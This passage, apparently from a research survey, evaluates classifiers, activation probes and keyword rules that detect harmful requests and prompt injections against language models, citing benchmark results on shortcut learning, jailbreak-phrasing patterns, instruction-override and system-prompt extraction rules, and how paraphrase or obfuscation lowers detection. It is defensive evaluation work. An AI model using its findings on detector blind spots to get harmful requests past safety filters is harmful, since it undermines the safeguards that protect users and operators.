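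### Question words in WildGuard's training data

Guard models train on far more data than these probes, but they can learn similar shortcuts. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for them in WildGuard, whose training data are public. They ranked each word $w$ by its local mutual information with a label $y$:

$$\text{LMI}(w, y) = p(w, y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

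The logarithm measures how much more likely the label becomes when the word is present, and $p(w,y)$ gives more weight to common words. If half of 1,000 training prompts are harmful, and "write" occurs in 200 prompts, 160 of them harmful, its score for the harmful label is $0.16 \times \ln(0.8/0.5) \approx 0.075$. If "thermite" occurs in 10, all harmful, its score is $0.01 \times \ln 2 \approx 0.007$. "Write" scores about eleven times as high, although "thermite" is a much better clue that a prompt is harmful.

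This measure therefore favours ordinary words that reflect style. In WildGuard's training data, the five strongest signs of a safe prompt were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can", while "write", "create" and "generate" were among the words associated with harm. This is because much of the data is synthetic, and the safe examples tend to be questions while the harmful ones tend to be commands. The probes above probably learned the opposite pattern from ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca, so whether a question looks suspicious depends on the dataset.

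To test whether individual words affect verdicts, Tasawong and colleagues drew between 1 and 100 words at random from the 100 most associated with harm and strung them together. WildGuard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard generally flagged more of these meaningless lists as they got longer, which didn't happen with lists of random words. Words associated with safety can also lead a guard to miss a harmful prompt. The lists show that the guards are sensitive to harm-associated words, but they are poor evidence about real prompts, because nobody sends such lists and one containing "controversial", "target" and "against" does sound hostile.

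The benchmarks are better evidence. Tasawong and colleagues measured what share of the words in each benchmark's harmless prompts are on WildGuard's safe list and on its harm list. The last column follows approximately from the recall and precision they report:

| Harmless prompts from | Words on the safe list (%) | Words on the harm list (%) | WildGuard's false alarm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
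| XSTest | 29.4 | 13.2 | 1 |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7 | 31.2 | 45 |
| OR-Bench | 14.6 | 29.8 | about 75 |

WildGuard does very well on XSTest's harmless prompts, which resemble its safe training prompts, but badly on those in JailbreakBench and OR-Bench. Wording may not fully explain the difference, because the harmless prompts in JailbreakBench and OR-Bench are also close in topic to harmful ones.

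WildGuard's results on XSTest's harmful prompts, however, are strong evidence that it does more than count keywords. In these prompts, 36.2% of the words are on the safe list and only 13.5% are on the harm list. A guard that only counted such words would let nearly all of the prompts through, but WildGuard caught 91.5% of them.

Tasawong and colleagues also tried to subtract the influence of the keywords, a method called counterfactual inference. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of the meaning but keeps the keywords, and ran the guard on both versions:

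$$f_{\text{corrected}}(X) = f(X) - \alpha\,\lambda\,f(X_{\text{shuffled}})$$

Here $f$ is the guard's raw score, $\lambda$ depends on the share of listed words in the prompt, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. These are WildGuard's averages over six benchmarks, in percent:

| Correction | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6 | 69.2 | 79.6 |
| Harm-associated words, $\alpha = 0.6$ | 90.9 | 72.7 | 80.8 |
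| Harm-associated words, $\alpha = 1$ | 86.3 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Safe-associated words, $\alpha = 1$ | 95.0 | 65.1 | 77.2 |

Correcting for harm-associated words reduces false alarms but misses more harmful prompts, while correcting for safe-associated words catches more harmful prompts but raises more false alarms. One reason is that a shuffled prompt still contains real evidence. A shuffled request to build a bomb still mentions a bomb, so subtracting the classifier's output on the shuffled prompt removes part of what made the original verdict correct. Raising the threshold for flagging a prompt also trades recall for precision, so a gain of about one point in F1 is little evidence that the correction removed a shortcut.

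### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

The hardest version of this test keeps the topic the same and changes only what the user wants done. For *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) built 450 pairs of requests. In each pair, one request asks for help that would enable harm, and the other asks for legitimate work on the same topic in a similar form. For example, one might ask for help deploying a malicious program and the other for help analysing it during an authorised investigation. Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every pair.

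Schwarz trained simple probes on 100 AdvBench requests and 100 Alpaca instructions. Each probe scores a prompt by its position along the direction from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one. Schwarz set the threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 AdvBench requests and then left it unchanged. The broad test in this table compares 320 further AdvBench requests with XSTest's 250 safe prompts, and the other columns use the main set of 70 pairs:

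| Language model | AUC, broad test | AUC, twins | Pairs ranked correctly | Harmful twins flagged (%) | Harmless twins flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 94.3 | 81.4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 100.0 | 97.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 94.3 | 68.6 |

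The probe on Llama flagged 69 of the 70 legitimate requests. Yet the harmful request outscored its legitimate twin in 83% to 93% of pairs, so the probes detect something about the requested action. But scores vary so much between pairs that a harmless request on one topic often outscores a harmful request on another. A better threshold helps only partly. When Schwarz chose a new one using labels from other twins, the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate was still 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing.

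More flexible classifiers on the same activations made the opposite mistake of missing harmful prompts. With thresholds set the same way, logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network flagged at most 21% of the harmless twins but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

Schwarz also trained two word-count classifiers on the same 200 prompts. They reached AUCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad test, almost as high as the probes' AUCs, but only 0.535 and 0.567 on the twins, which is close to guessing. So the probes use more than word counts, though a test with AdvBench and XSTest barely shows the difference.

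Schwarz's probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, while those of Wang and colleagues flagged 40% to 80%. The likely reason is that most of these prompts are questions, and a probe that learned harm from AdvBench's commands is unlikely to flag questions. Schwarz's word-count classifiers also flagged fewer than 5% of the prompts, almost certainly without understanding them. The gap would be unsurprising if Wang and colleagues trained their probes on harmful prompts that were mostly questions. A low false alarm rate on XSTest can therefore result from a classifier relying on phrasing, which is the shortcut the test should expose.

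Broader training data may help. Schwarz fitted other probes on 3,008 requests from a collection that covers 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories. On the 70 pairs, these probes caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests and flagged 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. They caught harmful requests less reliably on the other 380 pairs, which Schwarz divided into three sets, with recall between 56% and 91%. Schwarz also changed the method of reading the activations, so the improvement may not come from the data alone.

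The twins in each pair are not always closely matched. A language model that Schwarz used as a second judge found the same form of request in only 72% of its comparisons. A word-count classifier trained on some of the twins reached an AUC of 0.955 on the rest, so their wording clearly still differs. The language model agreed with 94% of the labels, but no second person checked them.

### When a word is real evidence

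Some words, such as the name of a nerve agent, are real evidence of harm, so a detector that relied on them would be better than one that ignored them.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to a label from features that are necessary but not sufficient for it, two kinds that researchers often group together. The paper defines the probability of necessity as the chance that replacing a feature would change the label, and the probability of sufficiency as the chance that adding the feature to an example without it would produce the label. An exclamation mark at the end of a request to build a bomb scores low on both. The word "bomb" has high necessity in that request, because replacing it with a random noun would usually make the request harmless, but low sufficiency, because it can also appear in a harmless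 question about history.

A good classifier should ignore the exclamation mark but use the word "bomb" together with its context. Joshi and colleagues found that deleting information about necessary features from a model's representations made it significantly worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another. WildGuard probably lost recall under the keyword correction for a similar reason.

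When "bomb" was replaced with "bread" in the swapped prompts, the correct label changed, but the probes mostly kept the original one. They gave too little weight to the word that mattered and too much to the surrounding phrasing. On XSTest, they made the opposite mistake, giving too much weight to words like "kill" and too little to the context. These errors need different remedies, so describing both as "reliance on surface patterns" obscures an important difference.

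*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) discusses a stricter proposal by Matt Gardner and colleagues, that any correlation between a single word and a label is spurious because context can always reverse what a word implies. Eisenstein replies that nearly every word correlates with the label in realistic data, so the proposal doesn't identify the dangerous correlations. In restaurant reviews, for example, "pizza" and "amazing" may both correlate with praise. Telling the two cases apart requires knowledge of the subject, namely that other reviewers may well dislike pizza but few will use "amazing" as a criticism.

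By that standard, the link between harm and commands is like the one for "pizza", because it depends on who wrote the dataset and reverses in another one. The link between harm and nerve agents is closer to the one for "amazing", though it too is weaker in toxicologists' requests. Relying on a word causes errors only where the word's association with harm doesn't hold, and how often that happens depends on an operator's users. A security company's staff may send requests like Schwarz's harmless twins all day, so a probe that flags 69% to 99% of them would be useless there, but it might rarely cause trouble on a recipe website.

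Tests built to break an association can also exaggerate how much a model depends on it. Joshi and colleagues compared one model's results on two sets of sentence pairs. When the second sentence did not follow from the first, the model was right 93.6% of the time on pairs from its usual dataset, but only 56.2% of the time on a purpose-built test with unfamiliar grammar. In both sets, the paired sentences shared most of their words, so word overlap can't explain the difference. XSTest, OR-Bench and the twins are purpose-built too, and some of the errors on them may come from other unfamiliar features of the prompts.

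## How many harmful requests do hand-written rules catch?

The probes in the last section often gave too much weight to certain words or phrasings. A rule-based filter relies only on words and phrasings, and its results can change greatly when its author rewrites the rules. On the same 50 AdvBench requests, the first version of one author's rules caught none and the second caught 31.

### From text to verdict

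A typical rule filter works in four steps:

1. Normalise the text, for example by converting it to lower case and replacing look-alike characters with ordinary letters.
2. Compare the text with every pattern.
3. Add up the points for the patterns that match.
4. Flag the prompt if the total exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the filter's threshold is 50 points. The earlier pattern for "pick" and "lock" gives 40, and another gives 30 when "noticing" comes soon after "without". "How do I pick my neighbour's lock without her noticing?" scores 70, so the filter flags it. "Is it legal to pick a lock?" scores 40 and passes, whereas the first pattern alone would have wrongly flagged it. "How do I open my neighbour's door without her noticing?" scores 30 and also passes, although it is just as harmful as the first prompt.

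Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited a much larger filter that they had built. It looks for prompt injections, not direct harmful requests. It checks four versions of each text against 93 patterns in seven categories. Another 50 terms contribute to a risk score from 0 to 100, and signs of ordinary work can cancel weak signals. The filter flags a text if the score exceeds 50 or if it detects a type of injection. It takes a median of 0.63 milliseconds per text.

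Small details of how keywords are matched can change the results. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a keyword score for a model's replies. The score ignores word boundaries, so "harm" matches "harmless" and "drug" matches "drugstore". A refusal that explains why the request is harmful and illegal can score 30, while a dangerous answer that contains none of the listed words scores 0.

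Filters also differ in how they count matches. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a project to remove dangerous biology from training data, sends a document to a learned classifier if it contains at least two listed terms. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) has a similar purpose but scores documents by the density of listed names, so a single mention in a long text adds little to the score. Neither method suits requests very well, because a one-sentence request may contain only one word that signals harm.

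### Three kinds of rule

Rules differ in which unseen prompts they can catch. An entity list matches names, such as those of explosives, in any sentence. An action-object pattern requires a verb, such as "make" or "build", followed by a word for a class of things, such as "bomb" or "explosive". An attack-phrasing pattern matches the wording of known jailbreaks or injections, whatever request they contain.

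Suppose an author has seen only "How do I make thermite at home?" and a few similar prompts, and writes one rule of each kind. The entity list contains thermite, dynamite and gunpowder. The action-object pattern covers those three names as well as "bomb" and "explosive". This is how the rules do on three new prompts:

| Rule | New entity: "How do I make a petrol bomb at home?" | New template: "Give me a recipe for thermite" | Harmless: "Why does thermite burn so hot?" |
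|---|---|---|---|
| Entity list | Missed | Caught | False alarm |
| Action-object pattern | Caught | Missed | Let through |
| Attack phrasing | Missed | Missed | Let through |

The action-object pattern catches the petrol bomb prompt only because the name contains the general word "bomb". It would miss a prompt about guncotton, an explosive whose name doesn't contain that word. The attack-phrasing rule would catch either harmful prompt inside a familiar jailbreak, but it would also flag a request for a bread recipe inside the same jailbreak.

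Like the lookup table in the earlier example, the entity list works with any template but catches no harmful requests about entities that aren't on it.

### Lists of pathogens

An entity list can catch only the harmful requests that name something on it. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) suggests that few harmful biology requests might do so. It presents 542 expert-written prompts that test whether language models refuse dangerous biology questions and answer safe ones. Models should refuse 398 of the prompts when they come from general users, including 249 in a highest-risk set.

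Of the 398 prompts, 174 (44%) are tagged as being about a pathogen or toxin on official control lists. In the highest-risk set, 82 of the 249 prompts (33%) have this tag. Even a filter using a complete list of regulated agents would therefore miss most of the prompts. In five of the 17 highest-risk themes, no prompts have the tag.

A longer list could include unregulated pathogens, but it would still miss the prompts that name no agent. Marshall and colleagues deliberately left the name out of some of these so that a model couldn't use it to recognise the danger. One published example is a question about how to isolate a virus from bat guano. The percentages are upper limits, not test results, because Marshall and colleagues tested only language models.

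Longer lists also raise more false alarms. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the paper on EleutherAI's project, describes a list of 6,178 terms that a language model extracted from 15,231 papers related to biological risk. The list caught 98% of the test documents it was meant to catch, with a precision of 58%. These figures and the reported accuracy of 69% imply that it also flagged about 54% of the harmless documents. Its terms include "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells", which can appear in harmless documents. On a second test set, the false alarm rate works out at about 69%, but that set includes documents that the researchers collected because the list had flagged them.

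The 98% figure is probably far too high for requests. A scientific paper contains thousands of words, so it has many chances to match the list. The test papers also came largely from the same source as the list.

Chen and colleagues left their entity list out of their F1 comparison because they designed it to cover only some kinds of harm. Combining it with a fine-tuned classifier did not consistently improve performance. The classifier may already have detected most of the documents that mention the listed names.

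### From 0 to 31 of 50 AdvBench requests

In *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule*, Maiorano (2026) tested rules that search a company's logs for attacks on its language model. The first version looked only for jailbreak phrasing, such as "developer mode", and matched none of 50 direct harmful requests from AdvBench. With only 50 prompts, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 7%.

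AdvBench's requests aren't wrapped in jailbreaks, so the rules failed for much the same reason as ProtectAI's injection detector did on JailbreakBench. We can't conclude much about rules in general from this result, because someone who wanted to catch such requests would have written different rules.

Maiorano then did so, adding 19 terms for harmful subjects, such as "phishing", and patterns that join verbs like "write" to objects like "malware". These are the numbers of prompts on which at least one rule fired:

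| Version of the rules | AdvBench (of 50) | HarmBench (of 50) | Harmless prompts (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak phrasing only | 0 | – | – |
| New terms and patterns, prototype | 31 | – | 4 |
| Same rules in the finished system | 30 | – | – |
| Same rules in a live search engine | 15 | 7 | 2 |

The fall from 30 to 15 came from the search engine, not the idea behind the rules. The engine didn't accept the marker for word boundaries, so Maiorano removed it, and the engine also treated capital and lowercase letters as different. A rule's recall therefore depends partly on the software that runs it.

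The false alarms are typical of keyword matching. In the prototype, "virus" matched a question about the history of computer viruses, and "phishing" matched a request from someone who wanted to train employees. Maiorano chose many of the 26 harmless prompts because they were easy to confuse with attacks, so ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer false alarms. With so few prompts, the confidence interval for the live engine's 7.7% false-alarm rate runs from about 2% to 24%.

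The 31 of 50 is not a result on unseen prompts, because Maiorano wrote the second version of the rules in response to the first version's failure on the same 50 requests. The paper nevertheless describes AdvBench as prompts that the rules' author never saw. It quotes two of the missed requests, about identity theft and malware, and both terms are on the new list.

HarmBench is a better test because Maiorano didn't revise the rules after seeing the results on it. The live engine caught 7 of the 50 HarmBench requests (14%), compared with 15 of 50 on AdvBench. Contamination may explain some of that difference, but HarmBench also covers subjects that the rules ignore, such as harassment and chemical weapons. The rules might have caught more HarmBench requests if the software had matched them as intended.

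New wording can also weaken rules that do cover the right subject. In Maiorano's companion paper, *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026), a pattern filter stopped fewer attacks when the same attacks were paraphrased.

### What the audit of 93 patterns found

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ran their 93-pattern filter on 5,000 texts, of which 3,479 were malicious. It caught 61.1% of the malicious texts and flagged 6.0% of the harmless ones. A 75-pattern injection filter in *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) caught only 14.1% of attacks, with 99.2% precision. Much of the difference in recall may come from the test data.

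About two thirds of the 5,000 texts consist of another text inside one of five fixed wrappers, which imitate the messages around a tool call. Four of the wrappers occur only with malicious texts and each contains its own attack phrase, while the fifth occurs only with harmless texts. A rule that checked only for the four malicious wrappers would catch 72.8% of the malicious texts with no false alarms, which is better than all 93 patterns.

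Most of the wrapped texts also appear in the data without a wrapper. The filter caught 42.6% of the malicious ones when they appeared alone and 67.6% when they were wrapped. On the 1,255 distinct texts without wrappers, its recall was 43.5%, with the same false alarm rate of 6.0%. Shared templates can therefore raise the score of a filter that has no training data, because they contain phrases that its patterns match.

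Recall also varied with the type of attack. The filter caught 91.5% of attempts to extract data but 52.5% of attacks labeled "semantic" in the dataset. Attempts to extract data probably use a narrower vocabulary, but the dataset includes no definitions of its categories, so this explanation is uncertain.

The audit also compares the filter with a fuller system that adds a measure of similarity to known examples. The fuller system can allow a text, block it or refer it to a person, so its score depends on how a referral counts:

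| System | Recall (%) | False alarm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 93 patterns alone | 61.1 | 6.0 |
| Fuller system, referrals count as flags | 94.8 | 11.7 |
| Fuller system, only blocks count as flags | 0.8 | 1.5 |

The fuller system referred 68.5% of all texts to a person, which makes it look like a strong detector in the second row, but few companies could review that many prompts. It hardly ever blocked anything by itself, so it looks useless in the third row. The patterns alone cannot refer texts, so their score is the same under both conventions.

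The fuller system also uses a different set of rules from the 93 patterns, so the first two rows don't show how much its extra stages add. Those rules alone caught 83.5% of the malicious texts but flagged 52.7% of the harmless ones. They flagged every harmless text that had a wrapper but only 7% of those without one.

Another rule, a check for passwords and suspicious code, blocked all 23 of the harmless texts that the fuller system stopped. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş had designed it for the model's replies, but the system ran it on the first 100 characters of each input. One of these texts was a question about how to reset a forgotten password.

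### Why rules work well on personal data

Rules work much better when their target has a regular form. A US social security number has three digits, then two, then four, so one pattern matches all of them, including those the rule's author has never seen. An entity list of explosives can't match names its author left out, because knowing the name of one explosive doesn't help the author work out the name of another.

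*SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared a keyword filter and a pattern filter with a fuller system on synthetic prompts that contain personal data. As well as matching patterns, the fuller system recognises names in context and compares prompts with a company's internal documents. Of the 60 unsafe prompts, the keyword filter caught 40.0%, the pattern filter 66.7% and the fuller system 70.0%, all without false alarms. The fuller system therefore caught only two more prompts than the pattern filter, and without its pattern-matching stage it caught 15.0%.

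On a set of policy violations, the fuller system caught all 45 unsafe prompts and the rules caught none. This test is closer to finding harmful requests, but the rules were written to match card numbers and passwords, so they would not be expected to catch policy violations. On 50 prompts about business situations, the keyword filter did best. It caught all 22 unsafe prompts and flagged half of the harmless ones, while the fuller system caught 15 of the unsafe prompts and flagged 79% of the harmless ones.

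All three sets are small and synthetic, and the paper's headline figures of 92% precision and 87% recall don't match its tables. The near tie on personal data is still plausible because such data has a regular form. Harmful requests have no such form, so the 66.7% is a poor estimate of how many of them a pattern filter would catch.

### What a fair rule baseline must disclose

Rules can be contaminated too, if their author has read the test prompts or revised the rules after seeing test results. Contamination is harder to detect in rules than in a learned classifier because there is no training set to search for duplicates. AdvBench has been public since 2023, so many people who write rules today have probably read some of it.

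A bad baseline can also mislead in the other direction. If the developers of a classifier spend months on it and ten minutes on a keyword list, the classifier will win, but the result says little about what rules can do. A fair comparison should therefore disclose four things about the rules:

- **Who wrote them.** An expert in the subject knows more names and phrasings than a programmer does, and the developer of a competing classifier has little reason to write good rules.
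- **What data the author used.** This includes benchmarks that the author had read before, and any data used to choose the threshold. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş acknowledge that they developed their system on the same 5,000 texts that they tested it on.
- **When the author stopped changing them.** The date should come before the first run on the test prompts. Any later version needs new test prompts.
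- **How much work went into them.** Maiorano reports two to four hours for each rule template, which is useful for judging what more effort might achieve.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş end their audit with a ten-item checklist for reporting such tests. The items include how each verdict is counted, how much the test data overlap with the detector's reference data, how the developers chose the threshold, and the score of a baseline that uses only the wrappers. The checklist doesn't cover who wrote the rules or how long that took.

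A researcher could meet all four conditions by giving the rules' author the same training prompts as the classifier, a fixed number of hours, and no access to the test set. The researcher would then run the finished rules once, on a split that shares no entities or templates with the training prompts.

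## Do neural classifiers beat rules and word counts on the same unseen prompts?

No published study appears to have tested rules and neural classifiers on the same unseen harmful requests. Studies of harmful requests compare neural classifiers with word counts but leave out rules, and the studies that include rules are about prompt injection. At the same false alarm rate, neural classifiers mostly catch more unseen harmful prompts than word counts do. Both catch far more injections than the rules tested so far. When the harmless prompts contain many alarming words, the neural classifiers' advantage often disappears.

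### Why the false alarm rates must match

Almost any learned classifier will catch more harmful prompts if an operator lowers its threshold, but it will also flag more harmless ones. If one detector catches 90% of harmful prompts and flags 10% of harmless ones, while another catches 70% and flags 1%, these figures don't show which is better. To compare them, a researcher can lower the second detector's threshold until it also flags 10% of the same harmless prompts. If it then catches 95% of the harmful ones, it is the better detector at that false-alarm rate.

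Most rule-based filters only give a yes or no, so the researcher has to adjust the classifier to match the rules' false alarm rate. That rate is often very low, which makes it hard to measure. A filter that flags none of 300 harmless prompts could still have a false alarm rate of about 1%.

### Word counts against neural classifiers on harmful requests

The most direct comparison is in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, despite its title. Akinrele and Gowda trained detectors on 694 prompts from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and Deepset, and tested them on 384 HarmBench requests and 384 Alpaca instructions. They removed test texts that also appeared in the training data, but not shared entities or templates. These are averages over three training samples, with recall in percent at three false alarm rates:

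| Detector | AUC | Recall at 1% | Recall at 5% | Recall at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 0.673 | 11.1 | 27.8 | 40.1 |
| The same, plus hand-written cues | 0.739 | 11.0 | 27.2 | 39.9 |
| Sentence embeddings with logistic regression | 0.828 | 18.7 | 41.5 | 52.7 |
| DeBERTa (text encoder) | 0.854 | 33.7 | 52.2 | 58.5 |
| RoBERTa (text encoder) | 0.868 | 43.6 | 58.3 | 63.0 |

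At a 1% false-alarm rate, RoBERTa catches about four times as many harmful requests as TF-IDF on prompts from new sources, compared with about twice as many on held-out prompts from the training sources (55% against 28%). The move to new sources lowered TF-IDF's AUC by 22 points and RoBERTa's by 11. RoBERTa still misses more than half of the new harmful requests at the 1% rate, even though Alpaca's everyday instructions are the easiest kind of harmless prompt. The 1% results are also noisy, because 1% of the 384 harmless prompts is about four.

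The hand-written cues mark phrases such as those used to try to override earlier instructions. They raised the AUC by 7 points but barely changed recall at any of the three false-positive rates, so they helped only at thresholds that flag more than 10% of harmless prompts.

Akinrele and Gowda didn't test rules alone. Maiorano's first rules matched none of 50 AdvBench requests, but they covered only jailbreak phrasing, so we can infer little from this result about how rules written for direct requests would compare with TF-IDF.

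Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, made the wording itself misleading. Their test has 1,712 harmful requests put into slang, persuasive arguments or jailbreaks, among other changes. It also has 536 harmless requests, either inside jailbreaks or with a word or two changed to sound violent or criminal. The learned classifiers trained on the same 4,000 examples, half of them harmful, except for Llama Guard 3, which they used as released. For each of 15 language models, Mishra and colleagues set every classifier's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused, typically 4.5%. These are medians over the 15 models:

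| Detector | AUC | Harmful prompts caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 0.75 | 23.9 |
| Latent Guard (compares activations with harmful and harmless averages) | 0.65 | 24.1 |
| Linear probe | 0.81 | 31.5 |
| Sentence embeddings with logistic regression | 0.79 | 32.7 |
| Sentence embeddings with a small neural network | 0.81 | 34.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 39.5 |

The embedding classifiers learned from the same examples as TF-IDF, so their lead of 9 to 11 points comes from how they represent and process the text. That lead would have been easy to miss on held-out prompts from the training sources, where TF-IDF's AUC was 0.96 to 0.98 and the embedding classifiers' was 0.98 to 0.99. Not every neural classifier beats word counts, though, since Latent Guard only ties with them. The language models themselves refused 32.1% of the harmful prompts, more than either Latent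 Guard or the word counts caught.

Even when false alarm rates are matched, the result depends on which harmless prompts the researcher uses to set the threshold. Mishra and colleagues also set thresholds using only the harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Probes trained on the full 4,000 examples then caught a share of harmful prompts 47 to 57 percentage points higher than the share the models refused. But at that threshold, the linear probe also flagged 59% of the harmless requests inside jailbreaks, while the models refused 4%.

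Two smaller results suggest that word counts fall behind when the training data lacks examples like the test prompts. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) studied a related task and found that a word-count classifier trained on synthetic conversations did significantly worse than a probe on the evaluation datasets. In Schwarz's tests on harmful and harmless twins, word counts had been close to guessing. Once the training data included other twins, word counts and a small text encoder reached AUCs of 0.865 to 0.955, and the language models' activations no longer had a measurable advantage on the main set.

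### Eight injection detectors on one benchmark

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested rules, word counts and neural detectors on the same prompts, but to detect prompt injection rather than harmful requests. Their rules flag any prompt that contains a phrase that overrides instructions, an attempt to extract a system prompt, a role-play opening or signs of encoding. They fixed the rules before testing and describe them as a lower bound, not a serious competitor.

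They trained three detectors on 27,093 prompts: TF-IDF with logistic regression and two text encoders, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. The other four came ready-made. The ordinary test has 2,070 injections and 1,848 harmless prompts. The look-alikes are 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as security or system prompts. The reformatted set takes 333 of these and wraps them in JSON (a data format), pads them with other text or puts an official-sounding instruction in front. These are percentages at each detector's fixed threshold, and several of the ordinary figures follow from the reported F1 scores:

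| Detector | Recall, ordinary | False alarms, ordinary | False alarms, look-alikes | Recall, obfuscated | False alarms, reformatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 3.5 | 0 | 22.9 | – | – |
| TF-IDF | 97.6 | 5.1 | 40.9 | 96.5 | 79.2 |
| DistilBERT | 98.8 | 2.5 | 47.0 | 98.8 | 78.3 |
| DeBERTa | 98.7 | 1.2 | 38.3 | 98.7 | 81.1 |
| ProtectAI | 85.8 | 4.6 | 21.6 | 90.6 | 45.3 |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4 | 45.2 | 80.4 | 97.0 | 100.0 |
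| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 36.9 | about 0 | 15.2 | 32.4 | 33.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 42.0 | 6.2 | 18.0 | 48.4 | 22.2 |

On ordinary prompts, the two trained encoders beat TF-IDF on both measures, so they can be ranked above it without matching rates. Easy test prompts partly hide the difference. A language model generated 39% of the test injections by paraphrasing a smaller set. TF-IDF's F1 was 0.996 and DeBERTa's 0.997 on the generated part of the test, compared with 0.947 and 0.983 on the rest.

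Shire and Kim tried every threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or above and recorded each classifier's lowest false alarm rate on the 872 look-alikes from public datasets. The rate was 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for TF-IDF and 27.7% for DistilBERT. The encoders' rates varied by 6 to 10 points between training runs, so the three are effectively tied. The encoders seem no better than the word counts at telling a discussion of an attack from an actual attack.

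The obfuscated set consists of test injections with swapped or invisible characters. The training data for all three trained detectors included the same tricks, so their high recall is weak evidence that they would catch new tricks.

Shire and Kim also tested the classifiers on new subject matter. They wrote injections in the vocabulary of medicine, law, finance and programming, and took harmless texts from datasets they hadn't used elsewhere. In programming, DistilBERT's recall fell to 43.5%, while TF-IDF caught 91.6% of the injections with fewer false alarms. In law, both flagged about a quarter of the harmless texts. Over all four fields, TF-IDF caught 96.7% of the injections with a false alarm rate of 6.7%. For DeBERTa, the paper gives only an F1 of 0.960, which implies a recall of at least 92% and a false alarm rate of at most about 8%, so DeBERTa is at best slightly ahead of TF-IDF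 here. Prompt Guard 2's F1 of 0.19 implies that it caught at most about a fifth of the attacks.

The rules can't be fairly compared with TF-IDF, because Shire and Kim don't report how many injections TF-IDF catches when it raises almost no false alarms. Prompt Guard 2 is a better comparison, since it also raised almost no false alarms on the ordinary test. It caught 36.9% of the injections, about ten times as many as the rules, and flagged fewer look-alikes. It wasn't trained on this benchmark either.

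These rules were weak, however. Shire and Kim used another set of patterns to sort the injections into types, and those patterns labelled 29% of the injections as explicit instructions to disregard earlier ones. The researchers could therefore have used patterns that match many more than 3.5% of the attacks, although those patterns might also have flagged many harmless prompts.

The split keeps all paraphrases of a prompt in either the training set or the test set, but both sets come from the same sources and use the same paraphrasing model. That paraphrasing model rewrote every harmless prompt in the main collection but only some of the attacks, so the trained detectors may partly be recognising its style, an advantage the rules did not have.

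### Seventy-five patterns and a linear classifier

The 75 patterns in *The Mirror Design Pattern* did better than Shire and Kim's rules, with a recall of 14.1%. J Alex Corll compared them with a linear support vector machine (SVM) that looks only at which sequences of three to five characters occur, and with the 22-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2. Corll trained the SVM on about 5,000 examples in which attacks and harmless texts have similar languages, topics, lengths and formats. The paper presents all three results as coming from the same 524 held-out texts:

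| Detector | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | False alarm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 patterns | 14.1 | 99.2 | not reported |
| Character SVM | 96.0 | 88.5 | 11.2 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 44.4 | 88.7 | 5.1 |

The figures in the first row can't come from those texts, which include 248 attacks. A recall of 14.1% would mean 35 hits, so precision would be 100% with no false alarms and 97.2% with one. A precision of 99.2% requires at least 117 hits for every false alarm, and at this recall that would take more than 800 attacks.

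Corll writes only that the patterns ran on the same evaluation corpus, and doesn't give their error counts. That corpus may be the training collection, which has about 2,500 attacks, because 352 hits and 3 false alarms would give both reported percentages. This is a guess, and other collections could fit too. A difference in corpus is unlikely to explain the whole 82-point gap in recall, but the exact size of the gap is unknown.

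The other two rows do share a test set, but their false alarm rates differ. The SVM flagged 31 of the 276 harmless texts, and Prompt Guard 2 flagged 14. The SVM also had the advantage of training on the same range of attack types and languages as the test set. Corll excluded training texts only if they were identical to a test text, so near-copies and shared templates could remain. Before Corll introduced this check, 18.6% of the evaluation data in one version had leaked into training.

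The neural detector, Prompt Guard 2, instead did better than the SVM on 2,386 harmless documents about security, many of which quote attacks. It flagged 21.3% of them, while the SVM flagged 51.9%. Raising the SVM's threshold reduced its rate to 12.3%, but Corll doesn't report how many attacks it would then catch. Both detectors caught about 21% of paraphrased JailbreakBench prompts, which are direct harmful requests that neither was built to detect.

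### What happens when the keywords are gone

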